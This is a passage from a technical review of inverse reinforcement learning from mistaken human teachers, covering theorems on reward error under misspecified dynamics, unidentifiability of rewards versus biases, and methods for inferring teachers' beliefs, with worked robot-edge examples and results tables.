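In most real uses, teachers see what the robot does, but research on how people reason about physics gives only partial support for the idea that this soon corrects their false beliefs. *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) found that adults were better at picking out the correct path of an object leaving a curved tube when they saw it in motion. But when Smith and colleagues let people watch the pendulum swing before drawing the ball's path, they found no sign that people used better physical principles, only that they got a better idea of how fast the ball was moving.

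Watching hardly helps people judge some things, such as the strength of a knot. In *Tangled Physics*, Croom and Firestone (2024) asked people which of two simple knots would hold better under a strong pull. Some of the knots are many times stronger than others, yet people's judgements didn't follow the real order, even when they saw videos or diagrams and correctly perceived how the strands crossed. Someone teaching a robot to tie up packages could therefore watch it every day and still prefer the weaker knot.

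Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues improved somewhat with experience of the robot arm, missing fewer necessary corrections in the second half of the session than in the first. But the difference between the good and the poor robot remained even when the researchers left out the first 32 of the 64 attempts.

Watching the robot can also give teachers false beliefs about it. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In several of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responses made it look as though it were learning. Teachers exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to suit the robot. Dallas and colleagues call this false impression the teacher's "illusion of perceived learning".

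Shaheen and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty: a cautious teacher may never let the robot do the thing that would prove the teacher wrong. For example, suppose an edge is safe, but a teacher is 90% sure that the robot slips there one time in three, and otherwise thinks it never slips. Each safe step along the edge multiplies the odds that the robot is prone to slipping by two thirds, so ten safe steps would reduce the teacher's confidence from 90% to about 13%. But a teacher who turns the robot away from every edge sees no such steps and stays at 90%.

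The opposite mistake, thinking a slippery edge is safe, is easier to discover. The teacher will send the robot along the edge, and it has only a 13% chance of taking five steps without slipping. Unfounded fears should therefore last longer than unfounded confidence, although the confidence may lead to the loss of a robot. Fears last even longer once the robot has learned from the teacher's feedback to avoid edges, because it will then stay away from them unprompted and the teacher will have even fewer chances to find out that they are safe.

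This arithmetic assumes that people update their beliefs sensibly when they see evidence. Shaheen and colleagues doubt this, citing research on risk perception in which beliefs often survive contrary evidence. They ask whether a teacher who saw the robot cross safely might attribute the success to something else. *Beyond mediation* (2025), an online experiment with 150 psychology students, gives some reason for this doubt. The students' expectations about a treatment affected their judgement of whether it worked, both indirectly, by changing what they did and so what evidence they saw, and directly. A teacher who is afraid of edges could likewise see few crossings and give too little weight to the ones that go well.

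## How wrong can the learned reward be?

No behavioural model of a person is perfect, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly correct model will give a nearly correct reward. Theoretical results on this question seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues are mostly optimistic. They proved that a tiny model error can ruin the learned reward, but that under certain conditions the reward error stays in proportion to the model error. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the dynamics the teacher plans with, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be close to the true one.

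### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the learner's model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a given state it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the teacher's real policy, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the learner's model predicts for a teacher with the same reward. The divergence is zero when the two match and grows when the teacher often does things to which the model assigns low probability.

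One example is the robot that can walk along a safe edge or make a detour. A teacher who believes the robot slips from the edge one time in three chooses the detour 93.5% of the time, but the learner's model predicts 1.8%. The divergence is about 3.5. It is about 0.13 for a teacher who expects a slip one time in ten.

The reward error is the squared distance between the true and learned parameters, the numbers that define the reward function, such as the worth of a detour. The detour's true worth is −4. The learner infers +2.67 from the more fearful teacher and −2 from the other, so the squared errors are about 44 and 4.

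### A tiny model error that ruins the reward

The negative result applies when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does. For any set of demonstrations and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, Hong and colleagues construct a teacher who stays within the limit but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the maximum the parameter range allows.

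The teacher is designed after the demonstrations are known. The teacher's true reward is very different from the one the learner would infer from those demonstrations. The teacher behaves as the learner's model predicts for that true reward, except for a strong attraction to the exact actions in the demonstrations. Each of those actions takes up a tiny part of the continuous range, so the attraction hardly changes the teacher's overall behaviour. But it makes the recorded actions the teacher's most likely ones, and a learner that doesn't know about the attraction infers the wrong reward from them.

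In the paper's example, a teacher picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter $\theta$ near 0 favours low numbers, and one near 1 favours high numbers. The teacher's $\theta$ is close to 0, but the teacher also gives a billion times the normal weight to a sliver around the number 1. A learner that sees the teacher pick 1 infers that $\theta$ is close to 1, which is almost the largest error possible. If the sliver is a trillionth wide, the KL divergence between the teacher's actual behaviour and the learner's model of it is only about 0.006.

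This teacher would pick from the sliver about three times in 10,000, so a learner that watched for longer would mostly see low numbers and correct its error. The theorem requires each recorded action to be the teacher's single most likely one, but the recording as a whole can still be unusual for that teacher. Hong and colleagues therefore doubt that such cases arise in practice. False beliefs about dynamics also differ from this example because they affect a whole range of actions, not just the recorded ones. Someone who overrates a robot's thrust at one setting will overrate it at nearby settings too.

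### When the error stays in proportion

The positive result of Hong and colleagues puts a limit on the average reward error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the squared reward error, averaged over the sets of demonstrations the teacher might give. The right side is the KL divergence, averaged over the states the teacher visits. Halving the model's divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

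The number $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Such a curve has a single peak, and a small change in the model can move that peak only a little. Both the teacher's real policy and the learner's model must meet the condition.

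Hong and colleagues illustrate the idea with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never reverse the preference. They also found a simple case where this fails. In a three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is the best move when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A learner that sees the teacher go up has two separate ranges of $\theta$ to choose from, and a slight change in its model could switch it from one to the other. Taken literally, the condition also fails in any state where the reward parameters don't affect the teacher's choice, because the curve there is flat.

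Even where the condition holds, $c$ can be tiny. With two options, the curvature is the probability of one option times the probability of the other. It is 0.25 when the teacher is undecided and close to zero when the teacher is nearly certain. Suppose the detour in the edge example could be worth anything between −4 and +2.67. At the upper end, the fearful teacher would choose the detour more than 99.99% of the time, so $c$ is about 0.00009. The limit on the squared error is then about 80,000, although the actual squared error is 44. But the limit is close to the actual error when the teacher is almost undecided and only slightly mistaken.

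A further result applies to false beliefs about dynamics. If the teacher and the learner's model differ only in their dynamics, the average KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. $\Delta_P$ is the largest total, over all actions, of the absolute differences between the believed and true probabilities of an action's outcomes. If the teacher overestimates an action's chance of success by five percentage points, the believed success probability is 0.05 too high and the believed failure probability is 0.05 too low, so $\Delta_P = 0.1$.

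With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit for this small mistake is 80. But the KL divergence in a task like this can't exceed about 21, whatever the teacher believes, so the limit is informative only when the teacher is wrong by less than about 1.3 percentage points. Hong and colleagues are right that the limit is linear in the size of the false belief, but it is far too loose to reassure a designer.

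The formula for the error that a false belief adds gives a tighter bound if the reward depends only on the state and the action. In the same task, the mistake of five percentage points can then shift each reward by at most 0.9, apart from potential shaping, which is still almost half of the range from −1 to 1.

### What the simulations found

The errors may be small even if the limits are loose, so Hong and colleagues also measured the errors that particular biases produce. In every experiment, the learner had to infer only one number.

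The simplest tests used the lava grids with the overconfident teacher, who underestimates the 30% chance that a move goes astray. The researchers lowered the teacher's estimate step by step in three layouts. The goal's true value was 3, and the learner considered values from 1 to 4. The reward error grew with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally. In one layout, the error rose much faster as the false belief grew than it did in the other two, and the KL divergence rose faster there too. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did, because the same false belief matters more in some layouts than in others. Teachers who gave too little weight to the future produced a similar pattern.

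The next experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was from how the teacher flew. Some simulated teachers misjudged how much sideways acceleration a unit of power would give, and the more biased ones used too little power to reach the pad. Others had a correct model of the physics but had only partly learned to play. In both cases the reward error again grew less than proportionally.

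For the last experiment, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. They tended not to allow properly for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players' pooled flights and treated it as the real human. They then gave the learner models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The reward error shrank as the human policy's share grew, and no small model error led to a terrible reward.

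These results are encouraging, but the design makes large surprises unlikely. The learner could never be wrong about the goal by more than 2, because it considered only values from 1 to 4. In the human experiment, the models improved along a straight path that ended at the exact answer. In practice, a designer doesn't know the answer, and may fix one bias while leaving another that used to cancel it out. The learner also had only one unknown number to estimate, which left little room for it to adjust the wrong feature, as it did in the edge example, where it could change the worth of both edges and detours.

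### A guarantee that has to cover every reward

Skalse and Abate set a harder test for a learner that assumes the behavioural model $f$ when the teacher really follows $g$. They call $f$ "ε-robust to misspecification with $g$" if, whatever the true reward is, every reward function that the learner could infer from the teacher's behaviour lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. The same bound must hold when the teacher follows $f$, and $f$ must be able to account for any behaviour that $g$ produces.

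Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with an all-or-nothing test, in which the learned reward must make exactly the same policies optimal as the true reward. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality passes this test with any teacher who takes every action at least sometimes but takes the best one most often. A learner that assumes perfect optimality passes only if the teacher really is perfectly optimal. But under any of the standard models, a learner with the wrong transition function fails, because the best action in the teacher's imagined world may not be best in the real one.

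At that point they still thought that nearly correct dynamics would "presumably" lead to a similar reward. The edge example shows that this can fail, because any false belief about slipping, however small, reverses the learned preference if the stakes are high enough. A teacher who thinks the robot slips from the safe edge one time in a hundred is almost right. With the hole worth −10, the learner puts the detour at −3.8, close to the true −4. With the hole worth −1,000, it puts the detour at about +6.

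### Measuring the distance between rewards

Skalse and Abate needed a better measure of how far a learned reward is from the true one than the distance between their parameters. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the parameters a lot but doesn't change the ranking of policies. A small change in the parameters can also reverse a ranking. If the teacher at the edge expects a slip 19% of the time, the learner infers −0.2 for the detour, and at 21% it infers +0.2. The squared errors are similar, about 14 and 18, but the best action is the edge in the first case and the detour in the second.

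They use a measure called STARC, which Skalse and other co-authors introduced in 2023. It works in three steps:

1. Remove everything that can't affect how the reward function ranks policies. This includes potential shaping. It also includes next-state redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.
2. Scale what is left to a length of one.
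3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

A STARC distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order. Unrelated reward functions and most randomly chosen pairs are about 0.5 apart. The measure is useful because it bounds regret, the value lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. Worst-case regret, as a share of the possible range, is guaranteed to be small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large. EPIC, an older and more popular measure, lacks this property. It can put two reward functions almost 1 apart when they differ only by next-state redistribution, even though both lead to the same behaviour in that environment.

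### Why a small error in the dynamics is enough

Using this measure, Skalse and Abate proved that if the learner's transition function differs at all from the one the teacher plans with, none of the standard behavioural models is $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. The learned reward may therefore be no closer to the true reward than a random one, contrary to what was hoped in 2023.

The proof depends on next-state redistribution. Suppose a robot gets across a wet floor 80% of the time, and the teacher believes it is 90%. Compare two teachers who both have this belief:

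| | Worth of crossing | Worth of slipping | Average the teacher expects | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 10 | −90 | 0 | −10 |
| Teacher B | −10 | 90 | 0 | +10 |

Both teachers think sending the robot across is worth nothing on average, so they behave identically. In reality, A should never send it and B always should. The learner sees the same behaviour from both, so it has to infer the same reward, which must be wrong for at least one of them. If their true rewards are a distance of 1 apart, the learned reward is at least 0.5 from one of them, which is where the theorem's figure comes from.

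A smaller error in the teacher's belief doesn't help. If the teacher believes the robot gets across 81% of the time, and the rewards are 190 for crossing and −810 for slipping, the teacher again expects an average of 0, but the true average is again −10.

Teacher B, who wants the robot to slip, has an unusual reward. In their longer paper of 2024, Skalse and Abate argue that assuming the true reward is an ordinary one isn't enough by itself to rule out such rewards, because every reward function, ordinary or not, has a very different one that produces the same behaviour. Giving the learner a built-in preference for some rewards over others isn't enough by itself either. Restricting both at once can help, so that the true reward belongs to a limited set and the learner considers only that set. The designer then has to choose a set that includes what the teacher really wants and excludes the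 very different rewards that produce the same behaviour.

Skalse and Abate found that the guarantee also fails if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor. The guarantee still holds if $\beta$ is wrong, so a learner can be mistaken about how noisy the teacher is and still rank policies correctly.

### Objections and replies

Skalse and Abate make three objections to the positive result of Hong and colleagues. They argue that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of how different two rewards are, and that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have. They also say that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition, and that the earlier paper doesn't establish whether it usually holds.

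Hong and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They admit that a reward may not vary smoothly with its parameters, and they recommend better measures for future work. They treat the uniqueness of the reward as a separate question. They also warn that a designer who trusts their bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it. They say that many natural biases satisfy log-concavity, but their experiments did not test this. They tested only for the steady relationship between the two errors that the theorem predicts.

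The objection about distance is weaker when the parameter has an obvious meaning. In Lunar Lander, an error of 0.1 means that the learner has placed the pad a tenth of the screen's width from its real position. STARC has the drawback of ignoring scale, so it treats the reversal of a near-tie as a complete failure. If the choice between the detour and the edge is the only thing at stake, the teacher chooses the detour 50.25% of the time when it is worth 0.01 more than the edge, and 49.75% of the time when it is worth 0.01 less. The STARC distance between these two rewards is 1, but the teacher would lose almost nothing if the robot confused them.

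Both theorems can be true because they apply to different problems. Teachers A and B have different rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well. The assumption of a single best-fitting reward rules out such pairs, which the negative theorem relies on.

| | Positive result of Hong and colleagues | Negative result of Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it covers | A family with one best fit | All rewards, including those that depend on the outcome of an action |
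| Error in the learner's model | KL divergence where the teacher actually goes | Any difference in the dynamics |
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | STARC distance |
| Conclusion | The average error has a proportional limit | No guarantee better than 0.5 |

Hong and colleagues' result matters more for a robot that learns two or three weights for well-chosen features, since that is closer to the problem they studied. The negative theorem matters more for a large neural network that can score every outcome separately, because such a network can represent many rewards that fit the same behaviour.

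Skalse and Abate proved that assuming Boltzmann rationality recovers the right optimal policies from a wide class of teachers who don't fit that model. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) therefore overstates their work in summarising it as showing that a wrong behavioural model "almost always" produces an incorrect reward. Skalse and Abate's theorem about dynamics shows that the learner isn't guaranteed to succeed, but not how often it will go wrong. Estimating that would require knowing which rewards and which false beliefs are common.

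### Newer guarantees

Recent theory gives sharper guarantees, but mainly for teachers who behave as the model assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the errors that come from too little data or from approximating the values. If the teacher doesn't follow the assumed model, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the teacher's. Better data and computation reduce the bounded errors but don't correct this mismatch.

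*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of false beliefs. Its learner chooses the conditions in which an expert demonstrates, such as the friction or the mass of an object. It first tries each set of conditions in turn, then picks whichever should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Over $n$ rounds, the loss from using the learned reward across those conditions shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. In tests, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

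The main results are for an expert who acts optimally, apart from noise, under each set of dynamics. Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee to other experts by adding an error proportional to the value the expert loses by acting suboptimally. This is consistent with the earlier positive result, because in maximum-entropy models the value a teacher loses equals the KL divergence between the teacher's policy and the optimal one, summed over the steps. For example, the fearful teacher at the edge loses about 3.5, and the divergence is also about 3.5.

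However, this extra error could be large with a human teacher. The method changes the dynamics between demonstrations, and people who don't notice that an object has become heavier or more slippery will plan with the old dynamics. The changes meant to reduce the learner's uncertainty would then give the teacher false beliefs.

### When a mistaken teacher reveals more

Chan and colleagues, whose catalogue of biases includes the illusion of control, found that the teacher's bias can be a source of information as well as a source of error, which is how all the results above treat it. According to Hong and colleagues' account of this work, a learner can infer the reward better from an irrational teacher than from an optimal one if it knows which kind of irrationality the teacher has. Skalse and Abate write that the experiments by Chan and colleagues also confirm that a wrong behavioural model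 can lead to large reward errors, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

The edge example makes this less surprising. If the teacher knows that the edge is safe, their choices reveal nothing about how bad the hole is. But a teacher who fears a slip one time in three chooses the detour 66% of the time if the hole is worth −4 and 93.5% of the time if it is worth −10. Only a learner that accounts for this fear can infer the hole's worth from how often the teacher chooses the detour.

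## Can a false belief be told apart from an unusual preference?

In the edge example, a teacher who values the detour at −4 and believes the chance of a slip is one in three takes the detour 93.5% of the time. So does a teacher who knows the edge is safe but values the detour at +2.67. Because the two behave identically on that map, the learner cannot tell them apart, however many demonstrations it sees there.

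### Two teachers and a second map

Many other teachers would behave the same way. Let $w$ be the worth of the detour and $p$ the teacher's estimate of the chance of slipping. The goal is worth 10 and the hole −10, so the teacher values the edge at $10 - 20p$ and the detour at $10 + w$. The choice depends only on the difference, $w + 20p$. Any teacher with $w + 20p = 2.67$ takes the detour 93.5% of the time, including one with $p = 0.1$ and $w = 0.67$ and one with $p = 0.5$ and $w = -7.33$.

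The fearful teacher and the detour-lover choose differently in the building without edges, where the short route has one detour and the long one has two. The fearful teacher takes the short route 98.2% of the time, and the detour-lover takes the long one 93.5% of the time. A single choice of the short route is therefore about 15 times as likely from the fearful teacher as from the detour-lover, and two in a row are about 230 times as likely.

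This works because both teachers hold the same beliefs about the second map. Neither is worried about slipping there, so the choice depends only on $w$. The learner can work out $w$ from the second map and then $p$ from the first.

If the teachers could also disagree about the second map, the tie would return. Suppose the detour-lover thinks the robot falls into a hole at the end of the long route one time in three. They would expect 12.67 from the short route and 8.67 from the long one, and would take the short route 98.2% of the time, as the fearful teacher does. A learner that allows a new false belief for every map can keep reconciling the wrong reward with the teacher's choices in this way. The designer needs reason to think that people are right about the second map, or that they carry the same false belief from one map to the next.

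A third map can test whether the belief carries over. If the values of $w$ and $p$ from the first two maps still hold, the fearful teacher will choose a similar edge over a route with two detours 79% of the time. A very different figure would mean that the belief has changed or that the model is wrong in some other way.

Teachers who disagree can also be useful. Cao and colleagues prove that, in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, a learner can under certain conditions identify a reward up to a constant by observing two agents who share it but plan with different dynamics or discount rates. In the edge example, someone who knows the edge is safe reveals what the detour is worth, and someone who fears it then reveals how bad the hole is. But the learner has to know what each teacher believes and that both want the same things.

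### When the teacher's way of planning is unknown

All of this assumes that the learner knows how the teacher turns rewards and beliefs into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. In their argument, the learner knows what the person would do in every state, so more data on behaviour wouldn't help.

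Every reward function is compatible with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few lines of code can turn the behaviour into any of these absurd pairs, which are therefore about as simple as a pair can be:

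- The planner ignores rewards, and the reward is zero everywhere. The teacher takes the detour by reflex and wants nothing.
- The planner maximises immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the teacher does and 0 for anything else. The teacher wants to make exactly the moves they make.
- The planner minimises immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the teacher does and 0 for anything else. The teacher hates every move they make and always picks the worst one.

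Another pair reverses the sign of the true reward and has the planner reverse it back before planning. This pair describes a person who wants to fall into the hole but reliably does the opposite of what they want. It produces the same behaviour as the true pair and is almost exactly as simple, but a robot that adopted its reward would head for the hole.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a complicated pair could still be the shortest program for the behaviour if it really produced that behaviour. The mirror image doesn't depend on the conjecture, though, since two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program.

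Watching the person in more environments doesn't help either. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets an experimenter choose environments to narrow down the reward, but it assumes that the agent behaves optimally. Without that assumption, the person might have the opposite reward and always choose the worst action for it, which would look the same in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, which it can't get from observation alone. They suggest that people share such assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

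### Fixing the planner

Gong and Zhang, whose method infers a reward and a belief together, reply that the impossibility result applies only when the planning process is unknown. Their learner assumes a particular process, so each combination of reward and belief implies particular behaviour. They concede that more than one combination may still fit the observed behaviour, and that having to learn the belief makes this ambiguity worse.

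The reply is correct, but it rules out only some of the bad explanations. A Boltzmann-rational teacher with a reward of zero would choose at random, so a teacher who takes the detour 93.5% of the time can't be acting by reflex. The reply also rules out a teacher who always picks the worst move.

A teacher's false belief can bring back the mirror image. In the example with the charging dock and the stairwell, someone who wants the robot at the dock and understands the buttons presses "up", and so does someone who wants it in the stairwell but thinks the buttons are swapped. Both plan in the same way, but the false belief reverses the second teacher's choice of button, as the minus sign did. If the teacher's goal can change from task to task, adding more tasks of this kind won't separate the two explanations, because reversed goals combined with a belief that the buttons are swapped fit every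 task too.

Another explanation that fits the behaviour is that the teacher wants to make exactly the moves they make. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher takes it, the soft Bellman equations give every state a value of zero. The future then makes no difference, so the reward fits the behaviour whatever the teacher believes. This ambiguity exists even when the learner's model is correct. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to potential shaping. A second map can rule out this reward, provided the reward has to be the same on both maps.

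### Learning the teacher's biases from data

A designer who assumes a particular planner may choose the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could work out the planner from data instead. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the learner knows the rewards for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

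The experiments used random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, five biased ones and a noisy version of each. Two of the biases were false beliefs about dynamics. The overconfident demonstrator overestimated the chance of a move's most likely outcome, and the underconfident one underestimated it.

The planner was a neural network built to imitate step-by-step planning. With known rewards, the researchers trained it on 7,000 tasks, then held it fixed and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 new tasks until its output matched the behaviour. Without known rewards, they first trained it to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together on 8,000 tasks. For comparison, they trained networks to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and used them without adjustment.

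The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner would get by using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Demonstrator | Planner assumed optimal | Planner assumed Boltzmann | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned from an optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
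| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |

Learning the planner gave better results on average, but for demonstrators with false beliefs it never beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by more than about two points. It helped there mainly by avoiding the risk of choosing the worse assumption. A learner could also score well on this test by finding the best square and staying there, even if it was wrong about the other squares.

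Shah and colleagues put more weight on the performance they lost by using a neural network. When they replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98.1%, and they conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favorable to learning than this conclusion suggests. Across all twelve demonstrators, the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, because it scored below 9% with two of the noisy ones.

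Without the optimal start, the average score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes more accurately than the version with the optimal start (72.4% against 63.6%). A designer who chose between the two by their predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, which is the danger Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

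### What breaks the tie, and what it costs

Reddy and colleagues infer a teacher's beliefs from several tasks with known rewards, because one task isn't enough. If the teacher always steers towards the same target, the learner can explain every action by supposing that the teacher thinks all actions lead straight there. Using different targets rules out this explanation. The method needs more demonstrations, which Villin and colleagues point out are expensive. It also assumes that the teacher's beliefs stay the same throughout, though practice on the early tasks may change them.

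**Tasks with known rewards.** Suppose the designer tells the teacher to treat the detour as a penalty of 4, and the teacher still takes it 93.5% of the time. The only unknown left is $p$, which must be one in three. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a similar example from tennis. A server wants to win, so the choice of serve is evidence of what the server believes. For this to work with a robot, the teacher has to adopt the assigned goal sincerely and keep the same beliefs when pursuing their own goals. Reddy and colleagues report that their method can in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct beliefs then usually become too difficult to learn.

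Reddy and colleagues also try a prior that beliefs lie near the truth, limiting the outcomes the teacher can expect to those that some real command would produce from the same state. This suits a teacher who mixes up the buttons, but it can't represent one who thinks the robot can pass through walls. On the edge map, a strong enough prior of this kind can lead the learner to assume the teacher knows the edge is safe and wrongly conclude that they like detours. To avoid this, the designer would also need a prior that few people like detours, which demonstrations on that map could never correct. If the designer starts out thinking that fear of edges is nine times as common as a love of detours, the odds will still be nine to one after 10,000 trips.

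The easiest option is to ask the teacher what they expect the robot to do. Before showing people a coffee-carrying robot, Gong and Zhang asked how much more likely it was to spill the coffee while using an umbrella, and how much they cared about the robot getting wet. There were 12 valid responses for a humanoid robot and 12 for a wheeled one. On a five-point scale, people rated the humanoid as more likely to spill (3.58 against 2.92) and cared more about keeping it dry (3.67 against 2.83). The robot's appearance seems to have changed both beliefs and preferences, so a learner can't safely assume that one stays fixed while the other varies.

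Answers on a five-point scale are not probabilities, and people may act on different beliefs from the ones they report. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are only partly aware of their own biases. These problems should be smaller for a question about whether the robot will slip than for one about how rational the teacher is.

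### Judging what happened instead of what might

Comparisons may offer another way to break the tie, because they let the teacher react to outcomes. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a teacher who compares two clips of a robot, either of which may stop before the task is finished. In their model, the teacher scores each clip by its "bootstrapped return", which adds a guess about the future to the rewards in the clip:

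$$\text{score} = V(s_T) + r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + \cdots + r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$$

The $r$ terms are the rewards within the clip, and $V(s_T)$ is the reward the teacher expects after the clip's last state. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ separately and doesn't assume that $V$ is correct. For example, someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure may prefer a clip in which it moves away, because they wrongly think it can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. A learner that assumes the teacher knows how the grid works would infer a reward at the left edge. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can instead assign the left edge a high $V$ and keep the reward at the treasure.

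Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if some reward function describes what the person wants and the person ranks clips using the same imagined rules for what happens after each clip ends. These rules can be wrong, but under them, the point where a clip stops must affect the future only temporarily. Any $r$ and $V$ that fit all the person's choices then give a reward that ranks long-run behaviour correctly.

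The test of the method used a 5 by 5 grid and two simulated people who wanted the robot in the same corner. One person thought the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the shared reward from either person, but it needed about 15,000 choices between short clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Few real teachers would make that many choices. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because $V$ was then the same for both and cancelled out.

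Clips with the same ending could separate the two teachers on the original edge map. Each teacher would compare a clip of the robot walking safely along the edge to the goal with a clip of it taking the detour. If they judge only what happened, the fearful teacher prefers the edge clip 98.2% of the time, because the robot arrived safely and avoided a penalty of 4, while the detour-lover prefers the detour clip 93.5% of the time.

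But the fearful teacher may think that the robot on the edge was reckless and got lucky. Marklund and Van Roy also consider people who score each action by how far it falls short of the best action they believe was available. If such a person is wrong about the dynamics, none of the three learning models in the paper is sure to recover the right reward. In the edge example, a fearful teacher who scores actions this way rates the edge 2.67 below the detour and prefers the detour clip 93.5% of the time, so the false belief again can't be told apart from an unusual preference.

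Marklund and Van Roy's experiments used only simulated people, so they don't show which way real teachers judge.

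## How can the teacher's beliefs be learned and corrected for?

A learner that knew the teacher's beliefs could correct for a false one by interpreting the teacher's behaviour with the believed dynamics, $T_H$, and planning the robot's behaviour with the true dynamics, $T$. At the safe edge, if the learner knows that the teacher expects a slip one time in three, it correctly infers that the detour is worth −4, and the robot then walks along the edge.

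The difficulty is finding out $T_H$. One strategy is to learn the teacher's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then use those beliefs to infer unknown goals. The other is to infer the beliefs and the reward together from the same feedback.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

A robot can learn its own dynamics by recording each state, action and next state. It can't learn the teacher's beliefs this way, because the recording doesn't include where the teacher expected the robot to go. Reddy and colleagues instead look for beliefs that would make the teacher's actions sensible, using a method they call inverse soft Q-learning.

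The teacher performs $n$ tasks, and the learner knows the reward function $R_i$ of each one. The method fits separate values $Q_i$ for every task, but a single $T_H$ for all of them. It tries to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Here $D_i$ is the record of what the teacher did in task $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the Boltzmann policy that follows from $Q_i$. On its own, this objective reveals nothing about beliefs, because the learner could choose values that reproduce the teacher's choices and leave $T_H$ at anything it likes. The method therefore adds a constraint. The soft Bellman error,

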